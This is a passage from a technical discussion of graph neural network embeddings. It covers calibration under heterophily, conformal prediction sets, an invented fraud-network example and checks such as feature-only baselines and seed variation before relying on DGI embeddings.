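| Texas | 21.9 | 21.6 | 15.4 |
| Cornell | 20.1 | 20.1 | 14.3 |
| Wisconsin | 19.3 | 19.1 | 14.7 |

Heterophily does not always make calibration poor. Scaling with a single temperature removes most of the calibration error on Roman-Empire, and Actor needs no correction. A GCN classifies only about 30% of Actor's nodes correctly, so its average confidence there must be similarly low.

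The calibration errors on the university graphs are partly due to the graphs' small size. Texas has about 128 test pages in this set-up, and a perfectly calibrated classifier whose confidences were spread evenly over ten bins would still show an error of about 9 points by chance. The correction is also fitted on only 18 pages. The measured errors are larger than chance alone would explain, but they are poor evidence about larger heterophilic graphs.

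Good overall calibration can hide poor results within groups of nodes, as good overall accuracy can. Tae and colleagues compared nodes with similar confidence and found that, on most datasets, predictions were more often correct for those with more same-class neighbours. The gaps were pronounced on homophilic and large graphs and mixed on heterophilic ones. So on a graph like Cora, confidence falls too little for nodes with neighbours from other classes. *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning* (2025) found that existing corrections reduce the overall calibration error on Cora and PubMed, but argues for correcting subgroups separately.

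A theorem by Tae and colleagues explains how this can happen. In the two-class block model, let $z$ be a node's averaged feature and $g(h)$ its expected class signal, $m\,(1+d(2h-1))/(d+1)$. If random variation in the neighbours' labels is ignored, the probability that the node belongs to the positive class is

$$P(y=+1 \mid z, h) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\bigl(-2\,g(h)\,z\,(d+1)/\sigma^2\bigr)}.$$

With four neighbours, $m = \sigma = 1$ and $z = 0.3$, this probability is 93% for a node with $h = 0.9$, 75% at $h = 0.6$ and 21% at $h = 0.1$. The three nodes have the same embedding, so no classifier that sees only $z$ can give the right probability for all of them. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and some of these may reveal what kind of neighbourhood a node has.

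HoTS had the lowest average error over the 18 graphs, at 4.8%, compared with 6.0% for temperature scaling and 11.4% without correction. But it estimates local homophily with a small GCN trained on the labels of 30% of the nodes, far more labels than DGI users usually have. As homophily estimates became noisier in a simulation, the fitted exponent that controls how strongly temperature depends on homophily fell from 1.01 to 0.18.

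Discarding low-confidence predictions also improves accuracy only modestly. Averaged over all graphs, the networks were right on 67.4% of nodes. Discarding the 30% of predictions with the lowest confidence raised this to 73.6%, or 73.8% with HoTS.

These results come from networks trained with labels. GRL-Safety tests two label-free methods but does not cover calibration. DGI's probe may well be overconfident, whereas a supervised GCN tends to be underconfident. With 512 inputs and 140 labelled nodes, a logistic regression can usually fit its training nodes perfectly, and its confidence then climbs towards 100% unless regularisation limits it.

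### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single predicted class with a set of classes. The user sets aside $n$ labelled nodes and computes $1 - P(\text{true class})$ for each. For 90% coverage, the user sorts these numbers from smallest to largest and takes the one at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold. The set for a new node contains every class $k$ with $1 - P(k)$ no larger than the threshold. The true class is in the set at least 90% of the time, however bad the classifier is, provided the set-aside nodes and the new nodes are interchangeable.

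DGI can meet this condition on a fixed graph. Its encoder trains on all nodes without labels, so it treats the set-aside nodes and the new ones alike if the user picks the set-aside nodes at random and doesn't train the probe on them. The guarantee no longer holds if the graph later changes in a way that affects the new nodes differently from the set-aside ones.

But the guarantee is again an average. If 5% of nodes have only unlike neighbours and their sets contain the true class only half the time, coverage of about 92% on the other nodes is enough to reach 90% overall. Separate thresholds for each group would fix this, but each group needs at least nine set-aside nodes for 90% coverage. Users can group nodes by degree, which they know for every node, but they can't group new nodes by local homophily, because that depends on labels they don't have. A poor embedding also makes the sets large,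 so they can meet the guarantee and still be useless, for example by containing every class.

### Fraudulent accounts among honest ones

Guo and colleagues mention financial graphs as a case where good average performance can hide the effects of rare fraud labels. As an invented example, suppose a payment network has 10,000 accounts, 100 of them fraudulent. Every account has ten links, and fraudulent accounts link only to honest ones. Of the 50,000 links, 49,000 join two honest accounts, so edge homophily is 0.98 and the graph looks strongly homophilic. However, adjusted homophily is about −0.01, and every fraudulent account has a local homophily of zero.

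Each account has one feature, with a mean of 1 for fraudulent accounts and 0 for honest ones, and noise with a standard deviation of 1/3. A rule that uses only this feature and catches 84 of the 100 fraudulent accounts also flags about 225 honest ones. Plain averaging over each account and its neighbours lowers the mean for fraudulent accounts to 1/11, which is also the mean for an honest account with one fraudulent neighbour. There can be 1,000 such honest accounts. A rule based on the average has to flag about 5,600 honest accounts to catch 84 fraudulent ones.

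Accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a classifier that calls every account honest is 99% accurate. Recall on the fraudulent class and the number of false alarms would reveal it. An encoder that keeps an account's own features separate from its neighbours' features would avoid most of the damage.

Calibration error would not reveal it either. Among the graphs Tae and colleagues tested, the closest real case is Tolokers, built by Platonov and colleagues, in which the nodes are crowd workers labelled by whether they were banned. The calibration error there was only 4.3% before any correction. But a model that gave every worker the same probability, equal to the overall share of bans, would have a calibration error of about zero and could not tell banned workers from the rest.

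### Checks before relying on an embedding

Comparing the embeddings with **a feature-only classifier** shows whether the edges helped. A user can train the same probe on the raw features and also try a small MLP. If the edges didn't help, the comparison cannot show whether they are useless or the encoder uses them badly, as DGI does on Roman-Empire. Small differences in accuracy also mean little. If exactly one of two classifiers is right on 40 of 200 test nodes, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about 3 points.

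Comparing the trained encoder with an untrained one of the same architecture shows how much the pretext training added, which is often little. The comparison requires the same well-regularised probe for both. It does not measure the harm done by averaging over neighbours, because both encoders average over the same ones.

**Accuracy by local homophily** is the most direct test for hidden failures, but it needs the most labels. A test node with four neighbours needs five labels, so a group of 30 such nodes can take 150. The group's accuracy still has a standard error of up to 9 points, which is precise enough to detect a gap of 40 points but not one of 10. Splitting the same test nodes by degree needs no extra labels. With either split, the user still can't tell which unlabelled nodes have unlike neighbours.

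Users can see which predictions depend on chance by training the encoder and probe several times with different random seeds and noting which nodes change predicted class. This needs no labels beyond those for the probe. But a prediction that never changes can still be wrong, because every run averages over the same unlike neighbours.

Users can test the effect of small edge changes in a similar way. They keep the encoder and probe frozen, delete a few percent of the edges at random, recompute the embeddings and count how many predictions change. This test gives little information about robustness to an attacker, who would choose which edges to change, and it doesn't measure whether the original predictions were right.

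### How far simple fixes go

Arguably, the problem is already manageable. GraphACL had the highest average accuracy on 14 of the 15 graphs that Xiao and colleagues tested. *Localized Contrastive Learning on Graphs* (2022) reports good results on three heterophilic graphs with a method that simply treats neighbours as positive pairs, and suggests that this works because different classes have different neighbourhoods. Networks designed for heterophily also narrow the gap between nodes with different local homophily. Simple methods can also train quickly. On Roman-Empire, Zhao and colleagues measured 0.1 seconds per training epoch for GCN-MLP and 100 seconds for GraphACL.

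This is a reasonable position for users with a few hundred labels, who can compare several encoders, add the raw features to the embedding, and keep whatever works best on their own graph. But no fix is safe to apply without testing, since GCN-MLP scores five points below DGI on Cora. It also reaches only 33% to 54% accuracy on nodes whose neighbours are all unlike them in the three citation graphs. Strong benchmark averages may not carry over to practice. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, reviewed twelve fields and judged that heterophily hurts the same models in almost all of them, and that the architectures at the top of public leaderboards are seldom the ones in use.

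Without labels, users can measure how much the embeddings vary between random seeds and when edges change, but not whether the embeddings are useful. The same vectors can suit one set of labels and fail on another.
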